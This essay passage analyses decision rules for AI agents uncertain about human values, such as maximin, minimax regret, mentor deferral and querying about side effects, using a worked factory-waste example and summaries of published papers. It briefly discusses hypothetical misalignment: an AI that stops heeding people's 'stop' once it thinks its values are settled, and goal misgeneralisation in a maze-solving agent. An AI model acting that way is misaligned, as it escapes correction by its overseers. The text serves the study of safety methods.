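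Maximising an average also works badly against an opponent who responds to the agent's choices. Suppose a convoy can take either of two equally good roads, and an enemy has one mine. If the planner thinks each road is equally likely to be mined, both have the same average score, so the planner has no reason to vary the route. If the convoy always takes the same road, an enemy who notices can hit it every time. Under the worst-case rule, the planner tosses a coin and the convoy meets the mine half the time. Demski thinks designers may want this protection even without a real opponent, and may accept a lower expected utility in return for a stronger guarantee.

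Armstrong's case is therefore strongest when designers know how the things they value trade off. It is weaker when they can name an objection but don't know how likely or serious it is. The worst-case rule needs an estimate of the harm but not of its probability.

### Exemptions become the new loopholes

People may not tolerate an agent that does nothing. Arbital warns that a sufficiently cautious AI might never act, or might be so inconvenient that its programmers bypass the caution in "safe-seeming cases". An optimiser would then exploit any flaw in how they defined those cases.

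Suppose the factory's agent has all nine hypotheses and does nothing. To get it working, the designer declares safe any plan that puts nothing into the river or the air, and lets the agent choose among those plans by output. Treatment and injection both qualify. Injection has the higher output, 8 compared with 4, so the agent injects the waste, and the true utility is −12. The hypotheses covered groundwater, so the worst-case rule would have ruled out injection, but the designer's exemption bypassed it. As with patches, the agent's choice depends on how well a short description separates good plans from bad ones.

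A narrower exemption would have worked better. The designer could ignore only the energy hypothesis, and only for plans that use at most one unit of energy. Treatment then scores 4 under the other eight hypotheses, while injection still scores −12 under the hypothesis that counts every harm, so the agent treats the waste. If energy does matter, the result can't be worse than −5, because any plan the agent chooses scores at least zero before the energy penalty, and the penalty for one unit is 5.

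Arbital's objection is a prediction about how programmers will behave, and the article gives no examples of it. Gillen quotes the objection in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* and expects his own limits to tempt designers in the same way, but he thinks his method at least avoids complete inaction. An agent that can copy its reference policy can still do something useful, such as match the factory managers' average of 1.84.

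### Learning instead of compromising

Even without an exemption, an agent can be less cautious if it expects evidence about which hypothesis is right. Suppose there are two hypotheses and three possible outcomes.

| Outcome | First hypothesis | Second hypothesis | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve the first hypothesis | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Serve the second hypothesis | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Compromise | 3 | 3 | 3 |

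Without any evidence, the agent compromises. Suppose instead that it will receive a signal that is right 75 per cent of the time, whichever hypothesis is correct. If it follows the signal, its expected score is 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 under both hypotheses. This beats the compromise, just as following the inspector's report beat treating the waste.

Better evidence recovers more of the value. Out of a possible 5, following the majority guarantees about 4.2 with three independent signals and about 4.5 with five. But the designer has to tell the agent how the evidence relates to each hypothesis. If a signal is no better than a coin toss, an agent that trusts it will get 2.5 on average instead of the predicted 3.75. Following the signal is better than compromising only if it is right more than 60 per cent of the time.

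Arbital describes two ways learning can go wrong. An AI might treat human behaviour as evidence about values until it can scan a brain directly, and then stop listening to people because its uncertainty about values is resolved. If the designers defined values badly, it might conclude that it should feed people heroin. Designers could prevent this by making the uncertainty impossible to resolve, but then the AI would learn nothing from human behaviour, including people shouting "stop!".

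In the example with two hypotheses, evidence helps because each hypothesis has a plan that scores well under it, so the gain from a correct signal can make up for the loss from a wrong one. In the factory example, no plan beats doing nothing if energy matters. Suppose an adviser is right 95 per cent of the time about whether energy matters, and the agent treats the waste only if she says it doesn't. If energy does matter, she will be wrong 5 per cent of the time, and the policy's expected score will be −0.05. The agent therefore ignores her and does nothing. Even if she were never wrong, following her advice would guarantee only zero, the same as doing nothing, so the worst-case rule would assign no value to consulting her.

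Adding *ε* times the value of a preferred goal to the lowest score, as in the discussion of stop signals, can fix this. Let the preferred goal be output plus the three harms. If the agent can't ask for advice, treatment scores 4*ε* − 1, so the agent will treat the waste only if *ε* is above 0.25. With the adviser, the preferred goal has an expected value of 0.95 × 4 = 3.8 if it is the right one, and the policy scores 3.8*ε* − 0.05, so any *ε* above about 0.013 is enough. Combining the two remedies works much better than using either alone, because reliable advice makes the possible loss small enough for a small weight to justify.

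### Asking someone who knows more

The agent can also hand a decision over to someone else. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, design an idealised agent with a mentor, which may be a human or a policy already known to be safe. The agent considers many models of the world, each of which predicts both events and rewards. It takes the most probable models, in order, until together they account for more than a fraction *β* of its belief. It then follows the policy whose lowest expected reward across these models is highest.

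All rewards lie between 0 and 1. If every available policy would earn 0 in the worst case, the agent lets the mentor choose its next action. Otherwise, it samples one model of the world and one of the mentor according to their probabilities, and calculates what the mentor would earn. If that reward exceeds the agent's own worst-case reward by more than a random margin, it also lets the mentor choose.

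Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent's policy does at least as well as the mentor's, while the probability that it asks the mentor falls to zero. In their example, a mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a coin, and the agent earns 1 for heads and 0.5 for tails. For any *β* below 1, the agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time, so pessimism doesn't limit it to imitating the mentor.

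They also prove that if *β* is high enough, the agent will probably never be the first to cause an event that has never happened before, even if nobody has described the event. To see why, imagine a model that matches the real world until the event happens and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. No observation can refute this model before the event, so it stays in the set and discourages the agent from causing the event. If the model has a prior probability of *w*, the agent respects the precedent with a probability of at least

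1 − (1 − *β*)/*w*

This protection can require extreme caution. If *w* is one in a million and the designers want to be 99 per cent sure, *β* must be at least 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while first, so that models resembling the real world gain probability and *β* can be lower.

In a factory where nobody has ever treated waste, such an agent would wait for the mentor to try it. If the mentor treated waste and the reward didn't drop to zero, the agent could then do the same. The agent would probably never inject waste if the mentor never did, even if nobody had thought about groundwater. But it also probably wouldn't treat waste if the mentor never did.

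The theorems assume that one of the agent's models is correct and that the rewards it observes are always above zero. They don't show how long the agent takes to match the mentor. Nobody can run the agent with a realistically large set of models, but Cohen and Hutter hope that practical approximations will keep some of the agent's properties.

Lowering *β* makes the agent bolder by removing unlikely models, but it can also remove the only model that counts a particular harm. Suppose the factory's agent drops its least likely hypotheses, with *β* at 0.95. If the energy hypothesis has a probability of 1 per cent, the agent ignores it and treats the waste. But if the only hypothesis that counts groundwater has a probability of 1 per cent, the agent ignores that too and injects the waste. A participant in the discussion of *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* suggests a similar rule, which forbids any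 plan with at least a 5 per cent chance of scoring below some threshold. He finds it inelegant because it needs two arbitrary numbers. Both methods also need probabilities for the hypotheses, which the worst-case rule was supposed to do without.

### When the agent loses most of the value

A larger set can't raise the guarantee, but this doesn't show how much true utility the designer loses. If coverage holds, there is a simple limit. Let π* be the best policy by the true utility *u*, and let *d* be the most by which any hypothesis underrates it. The lowest score of π* is then E[ *u* | π* ] − *d*. The agent chooses a policy whose lowest score *g* is at least as high, and the true utility of that policy is at least *g*. So

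E[ *u* | chosen policy ] ≥ *g* ≥ E[ *u* | π* ] − *d*

and the designer loses at most *d*. In the factory, the energy hypothesis underrates treatment by 5, and treatment is worth only 4, so the limit allows the agent to lose everything, which it does. If the penalty were 1 per unit of energy, the limit would be 1. The agent would in fact lose nothing, because treatment would still score 3 and be the best plan. The designer can lose most of the available value only if some hypothesis underrates the best policy by more than half of what it is worth.

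The larger the set of hypotheses, the more likely it is that at least one gives a good plan a negative score. Suppose each hypothesis independently has a 1 per cent chance of doing so for a particular plan. The chance that at least one does is 63 per cent with 100 hypotheses and over 99 per cent with 500. However, if the agent knows 1,000 good plans and the objections to each are independent, about six or seven plans will get no negative score from any of the 500 hypotheses. Real hypotheses overlap, and so do real plans, so these figures only illustrate that adding hypotheses reduces the number of acceptable plans, while knowing more plans increases it.

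A more capable agent may therefore lose less. Suppose the factory's agent finds a way to save one unit of energy elsewhere by giving up one unit of output. Combining this with treatment scores 3 under all nine hypotheses. The agent adopts the combined plan, and the designer loses a quarter of the available value instead of all of it.

The loss also depends on what the designer compares the agent's result with. With nine hypotheses and the original five plans, the agent gets the same as the status quo, 4 less than the best plan would yield, and 12 more than an agent with only the first two patches. Under the designer's probabilities, the worst-case rule can never have higher expected utility than averaging, because an averaging agent chooses the policy with the highest expected utility. The gap is 3.95 when the energy hypothesis has a probability of 1 per cent, and zero when that probability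 is 90 per cent.

The loss also depends on how long the AI waits. Another comment on *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* suggests that the AI should keep its options open while people work out what they value, because working that out would take very little time compared with the future at stake. If a factory that could run for ten years stands idle for a month while its designers settle the energy question, it loses less than 1 per cent of its working life. But if no evidence ever settles the question, the agent stays idle permanently.

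Cohen and Hutter cite an experimental finding by Gaskett (2003) that always planning for the worst possible return did more harm than good. Gaskett's agents were pessimistic about chance events rather than about what people value, so the result doesn't show how much an agent with several utility hypotheses would lose. In the factory example, wrongly doing nothing leads to a loss of 4 and wrongly treating the waste leads to a loss of 1. The worst-case rule ignores this difference, while minimax regret takes it into account.

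## Minimising the largest regret instead

The regret of a plan under a utility hypothesis is how far its expected score falls short of the best available plan's score under the same hypothesis. Minimax regret picks the plan whose largest regret across the hypothesis set is smallest. In symbols, the agent picks the policy π that minimises

max over *v* in *V* of ( max over π′ of E[ *v*(*X*) | π′ ] − E[ *v*(*X*) | π ] )

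*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) traces the rule to the statistician Leonard Savage, who suggested it but didn't endorse it.

The table gives each plan's regret in the factory under the nine hypotheses that left the agent idle under the worst-case rule.

| Hypothesis | Best score | N: nothing | A: dump | B: burn | C: inject | D: treat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
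| Output | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Output + river | 9 | 9 | 19 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Output + air | 10 | 10 | 0 | 21 | 2 | 6 |
| Output + groundwater | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 22 | 6 |
| Output + river + air | 8 | 8 | 18 | 19 | 0 | 4 |
| Output + river + groundwater | 9 | 9 | 19 | 0 | 21 | 5 |
| Output + air + groundwater | 10 | 10 | 0 | 21 | 22 | 6 |
| Output + all three harms | 4 | 4 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 0 |
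| The same, minus 5 per unit of energy | 0 | 0 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 1 |
| **Largest regret** | | **10** | **19** | **21** | **22** | **6** |

The agent treats the waste. Doing nothing never scores below zero, but it has a regret of 10, because dumping the waste would have gained 10 if river harm doesn't matter. The energy hypothesis, which was enough to stop the agent under the worst-case rule, gives treatment a regret of only 1. The penalty for a unit of energy would have to rise from 5 to more than 14 before the agent preferred to do nothing.

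The agent doesn't have to stay idle even if its two hypotheses, *v* and −*v*, are opposites. If its only plan scores 3 under *v* and −3 under −*v*, its largest regret is 3 whether it carries out the plan or does nothing. Choosing between the two by coin toss reduces this to 1.5.

Randomising is less desirable in the factory. The agent can reduce its largest regret from 6 to 5.7 by treating the waste 95 per cent of the time and dumping it in the river the other 5 per cent, to hedge against the possibility that the river doesn't matter. From now on, we will assume that the agent must choose a single plan.

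### A guarantee relative to the best plan

Let *r* be the largest regret of the chosen policy and π* the best policy by the true utility *u*. If coverage holds, *u* is one of the hypotheses, so

E[ *u* | chosen policy ] ≥ E[ *u* | π* ] − *r*

In the factory, this guarantees a true utility of at least 4 − 6 = −2. The agent actually gets 4, but the guarantee no longer rules out a result worse than the status quo.

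Minimax regret can choose a harmful plan even when the hypothesis set includes the true utility. Suppose dumping the waste has an output of 17 instead of 10, with the same river harm, so its true utility is −3. Treatment now has a regret of 13 under the output hypothesis. The largest regret of dumping is 12, under the hypotheses that count river harm but not air harm, so the agent dumps the waste. The worst-case rule would have rejected this plan, but under minimax regret, a large enough gain if the river doesn't matter can outweigh the harm if it does.

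Finding more plans can also make the guarantee weaker. Under the worst-case rule, a new plan could never lower the guaranteed score, but under minimax regret it can raise the best score under some hypothesis and so increase the regret of every other plan. For example, if an agent with the original five plans discovers that closing other production lines would save seven units of energy and cost 15 units of output, the new plan scores 20 under the energy hypothesis. The largest regret is then 20 for doing nothing, 21 for treatment and 25 for the closure, so the agent switches from treatment to doing nothing, even though it doesn't use the new plan.

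In return, the designer no longer needs a status quo baseline. Adding a constant to a hypothesis changes the best score and the chosen plan's score equally, so the regret stays the same. In the earlier example, the agent wrongly believed that the workers would dump the waste, and the worst-case rule led it to dump the waste itself. With the same false belief, minimax regret leads it to treat the waste, because the belief affects only the predicted result of doing nothing.

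### Omissions and units

Minimax regret doesn't help when every hypothesis leaves out the same harm. If none of them counts groundwater or energy, four hypotheses remain: output alone, output with river harm, output with air harm, and output with both. The largest regret is 2 for injection and 6 for treatment, so the agent injects the waste, as it did under the worst-case rule. The minimax regret is 2 for this incomplete set and 6 for the nine hypotheses, so the incomplete set looks better, as it did with the guaranteed score.

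The choice of units causes a more serious problem than before. Suppose the designer adds "ten times output" to the nine hypotheses. It expresses exactly the same preferences as "output", but treatment scores 40 under it and dumping scores 100, so treatment's largest regret rises to 60. Doing nothing has a largest regret of 100, and the other plans' largest regrets don't change. The smallest is now 19, for dumping the waste, so the agent dumps it and the true utility is −10. Multiplying output by anything above about 3.2 has the same effect.

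Under the worst-case rule, changing the units could affect which acceptable plan the agent chose, but it couldn't make a plan acceptable if it scored below zero. Minimax regret compares the sizes of gains and losses across hypotheses, so a designer who uses it has to decide how much a unit under one hypothesis is worth under another.

One fix is to rescale each hypothesis so that its best plan scores 1 and its worst scores 0. "Ten times output" then becomes identical to "output", and the agent chooses to treat the waste, which has a largest regret of 0.6. But the rescaling depends on the worst plan the agent knows. Suppose it discovers a useless plan that does 1,000 units of harm to the river. On the new scale, the difference between dumping and the best plan shrinks to less than 0.02 under every hypothesis that counts the river. Learning of this plan therefore makes the agent dump the waste.

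### Regret across training situations

The problem with units disappears if there is only one utility function and the agent compares its regret across situations. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses regret this way to reduce goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains competent in new situations but pursues a goal that only coincided with the intended one in training. In one of the paper's tasks, a simulated mouse gets a reward for reaching cheese in a maze. The cheese is in the top-left corner of most training mazes, so a mouse that always goes to that corner does almost as well in training as one that looks for the cheese. In the test mazes, the cheese can be anywhere.

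Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and a share α of the training mazes distinguish the two goals. A mouse that always goes to the corner then loses at most α on average. If training stops once the average reward is within ε of the maximum, and α is no larger than ε, the mouse may never learn to look for the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the mouse's largest regret is within ε of the minimum. Such a mouse gets within ε of the highest possible reward on any mixture of mazes.

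This guarantee is much stronger than the one in the factory because the mouse can see which maze it is in. A single policy can do as well as possible in every maze, so the largest regret can be reduced to zero. The factory's agent can't see which utility hypothesis is true, so no plan is best under all nine, and some regret is unavoidable.

In the experiments, ordinary training drew mazes from a fixed distribution. The regret-based methods kept a store of the mazes on which the mouse had the highest estimated regret, and trained it on those. One of these methods also edited the stored mazes to produce similar ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied α in three tasks:

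| Task | Goal the agent may learn instead | Distinguishing mazes that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reach cheese, usually in the corner | Reach the corner | About 10% |
| Reach cheese, usually on a dish | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Use keys to open chests, with keys usually scarce | Collect keys | About 10% |

In the corner task, every regret-based method worked when 1 per cent of the mazes were distinguishing. The strongest method edited mazes and calculated the best achievable reward exactly. It worked in all three tasks at every share tested above zero, down to one maze in 100,000. When distinguishing mazes were very rare in the dish task, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did less to prevent misgeneralisation than 200 million steps of most regret-based methods.

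Calculating the best achievable reward exactly requires a program that can solve the maze. Without one, the researchers used the highest reward the mouse had ever earned in that maze, so their estimate of regret left out any gain beyond that reward. In the task with keys and chests, high rewards were so hard to reach by chance that this estimate was misleading, and the editing method did worse than ordinary training.

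Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried training on the mazes where the mouse earned the lowest reward, which corresponds to the worst-case rule. In the corner task, the store usually filled with mazes in which walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. These made up about 80 per cent of the store, compared with 18 per cent of ordinary training mazes. The mouse didn't even learn to do well when the cheese was in the corner. An unsolvable maze has the lowest possible reward but no regret, since no policy could do better, so the regret-based methods quickly discarded such mazes.

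These experiments assume that the reward is correct, even in unusual mazes, and don't test regret over several reward functions. Abdel Sadek and colleagues warn that the reward may not be correct in practice. If the factory agent's reward omitted groundwater, injecting the waste would be the best plan in every training factory, so training on high-regret situations wouldn't discourage it.

### Asking about rewards

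When the reward is uncertain, an agent can use regret to decide what to ask. In a method first presented in 2009, Regan and Boutilier start with a lower and an upper bound on the reward for each action in each state. The hypothesis set contains every reward function within these bounds. The agent asks yes-or-no questions of the form "is this reward at least *b*?", where *b* is the midpoint between the current bounds, so each answer halves the range for that reward.

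To minimise the largest regret, the program starts with a short list of reward functions, each paired with a rival policy, and computes the policy whose largest regret on that list is smallest. It then searches the whole set for the reward function and rival policy that give this policy the most regret. It adds that pair to the list and repeats both steps until the search finds no pair that gives more regret than those already listed.

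Regan and Boutilier compare two ways of choosing which reward to ask about next. The first picks the reward with the widest range of possible values. The second multiplies each range by how often the agent's policy or the rival policy takes the corresponding action, then picks the reward with the largest product, so it ignores rewards for actions that neither policy takes.

Suppose the factory's designer says only that dumping is worth between −10 and 10, burning between −11 and 9, injection between −12 and 8, and treatment between −1 and 4, with doing nothing fixed at 0. The second method asks these questions in order:

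| Question | Answer | Plan the agent then prefers | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | N: do nothing | 10 |
| Is dumping worth at least 0? | No | N: do nothing | 9 |
| Is burning worth at least −1? | No | N: do nothing | 8 |
| Is injection worth at least −2? | No | D: treat | 1 |

The agent does nothing at first because these bounds allow more combinations than the nine hypotheses did. Treatment could be worth −1 while dumping is worth 10, which gives treatment a largest regret of 11. So minimax regret can also lead to inaction if the set is loose enough, but here three answers end the inaction. The agent doesn't need to ask about treatment, the plan it finally chooses.

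Regan and Boutilier tested the method on 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, using a simulated user who answered every question correctly. With the second way of choosing questions, the largest regret fell to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, which proved that the agent had found an optimal policy. It had found a nearly optimal one after fewer than 50. At the end, the total width of the ranges was still 67.8 per cent of its starting value, so the agent still didn't know most of the reward function. Asking about the widest range first reduced the total width to 15.6 per cent but lowered the regret more slowly.

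They also tried a problem with 900 unknown rewards, in which a system divides computing resources between two servers. After 200 questions, the largest regret was almost zero, and the agent had asked about only 12 per cent of the rewards. When the agent used the worst-case rule to choose its policies and questions, it asked about 68 per cent. After the first few questions, the regret method's policies were better even when measured by their lowest possible reward, because its questions had removed more of the relevant uncertainty.

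The main drawback was the amount of computation required. An exact solution was practical only for small problems, although a faster approximation had an average error well under 10 per cent.

### Asking about side effects

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) takes a more cautious approach. The agent knows its task and sorts the features of its surroundings into those it may change, those it must not change, and those it is unsure about. It leaves the last group alone until the user gives permission. The agent uses regret only to choose which question to ask, so a badly chosen question can waste an opportunity but can't make the agent do something the user hasn't allowed.

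The agent can ask a single question about *k* features. It first works out which features could matter by finding the best plan for each possible set of permissions. In one example, a robot has to reach a switch. The quickest route dirties a carpet, and others involve moving boxes or opening a door. The robot never needs to ask about a box or door that no best plan would disturb. The agent then imagines an opponent who knows the true permissions and could have asked about a different set of *k* features. A question's regret is the most that the opponent's question could have gained over it, and the agent asks the question with the smallest regret.

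Zhang and colleagues ran 1,500 trials on a six-by-six grid with ten carpets in random positions and at least one route that crossed none of them. Their algorithm always found the question that minimised the largest regret, much faster than checking every possible question. A simpler method that added features greedily did nearly as well when *k* was small, but fell behind as *k* grew. The difference was greatest when the robot could ask about four features and all ten carpets mattered. When *k* was close to the number of uncertain features, even random questions worked well. The published regrets are scaled from 0 for the best possible question to 1 for a useless one, so readers can use them to compare ways of choosing a question, but not to tell how much a single question improves the robot's route.

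The approach can solve an earlier problem in the factory, where a ban on changing anything unmentioned also ruled out treatment because it uses energy. The agent could ask for permission to use the energy. But suppose its task is output, it is unsure about the river, the air, the groundwater and energy, and it can ask about only three of them. If it doesn't ask about energy, it risks losing 4, the output from treatment. If it leaves out any one of the others instead, it risks losing at least 8. It therefore asks whether it may cause the three harms, is refused each time and does nothing. A designer could have predicted those answers, but minimax regret doesn't account for how likely they are.

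*Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, a later paper by Zhang and colleagues, covers agents that don't yet know a safe way to do their task. The goal is for the agent to find a safe plan, or prove that none exists, by asking about as few side effects as possible. In the factory, such an agent would have to keep asking until it had asked about energy.

### Features that no hypothesis contains

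A question can reveal a feature that nobody listed if it asks about a whole plan. The question "is injection worth at least −2?" doesn't mention groundwater, but a designer who knows there are wells near the site can answer no because of them. If the designer forgets the wells and answers yes, the agent chooses injection, which then has a largest regret of only 6.

The agent must also have a reason to ask. In the example, it had one because the designer gave injection a wide range of possible values. If the designer had instead calculated the range from output, river harm and air harm, injection would have been worth exactly 8. With no uncertainty about that value, the agent would not have asked about it under either of Regan and Boutilier's methods, and it would have injected the waste.

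Questions about features are more limited. Zhang and colleagues assume that the agent has a complete model of how its actions change its surroundings. If that model includes groundwater, the agent won't change the groundwater without permission, even if the designer never thought about it. If the model records only that the waste has left the site, the agent can't ask about the groundwater and has no reason to avoid harming it.

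*Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) addresses agents that don't know about a side effect or its penalty, such as a robot that dirties a rug by pushing a box over it. Its proposals include learning from user feedback and changing the environment. Feedback can reveal the damage because someone can see the dirty rug, even if the robot had no way to ask about it. In the factory, someone would have to test the wells, and by then the agent might already have injected the waste.
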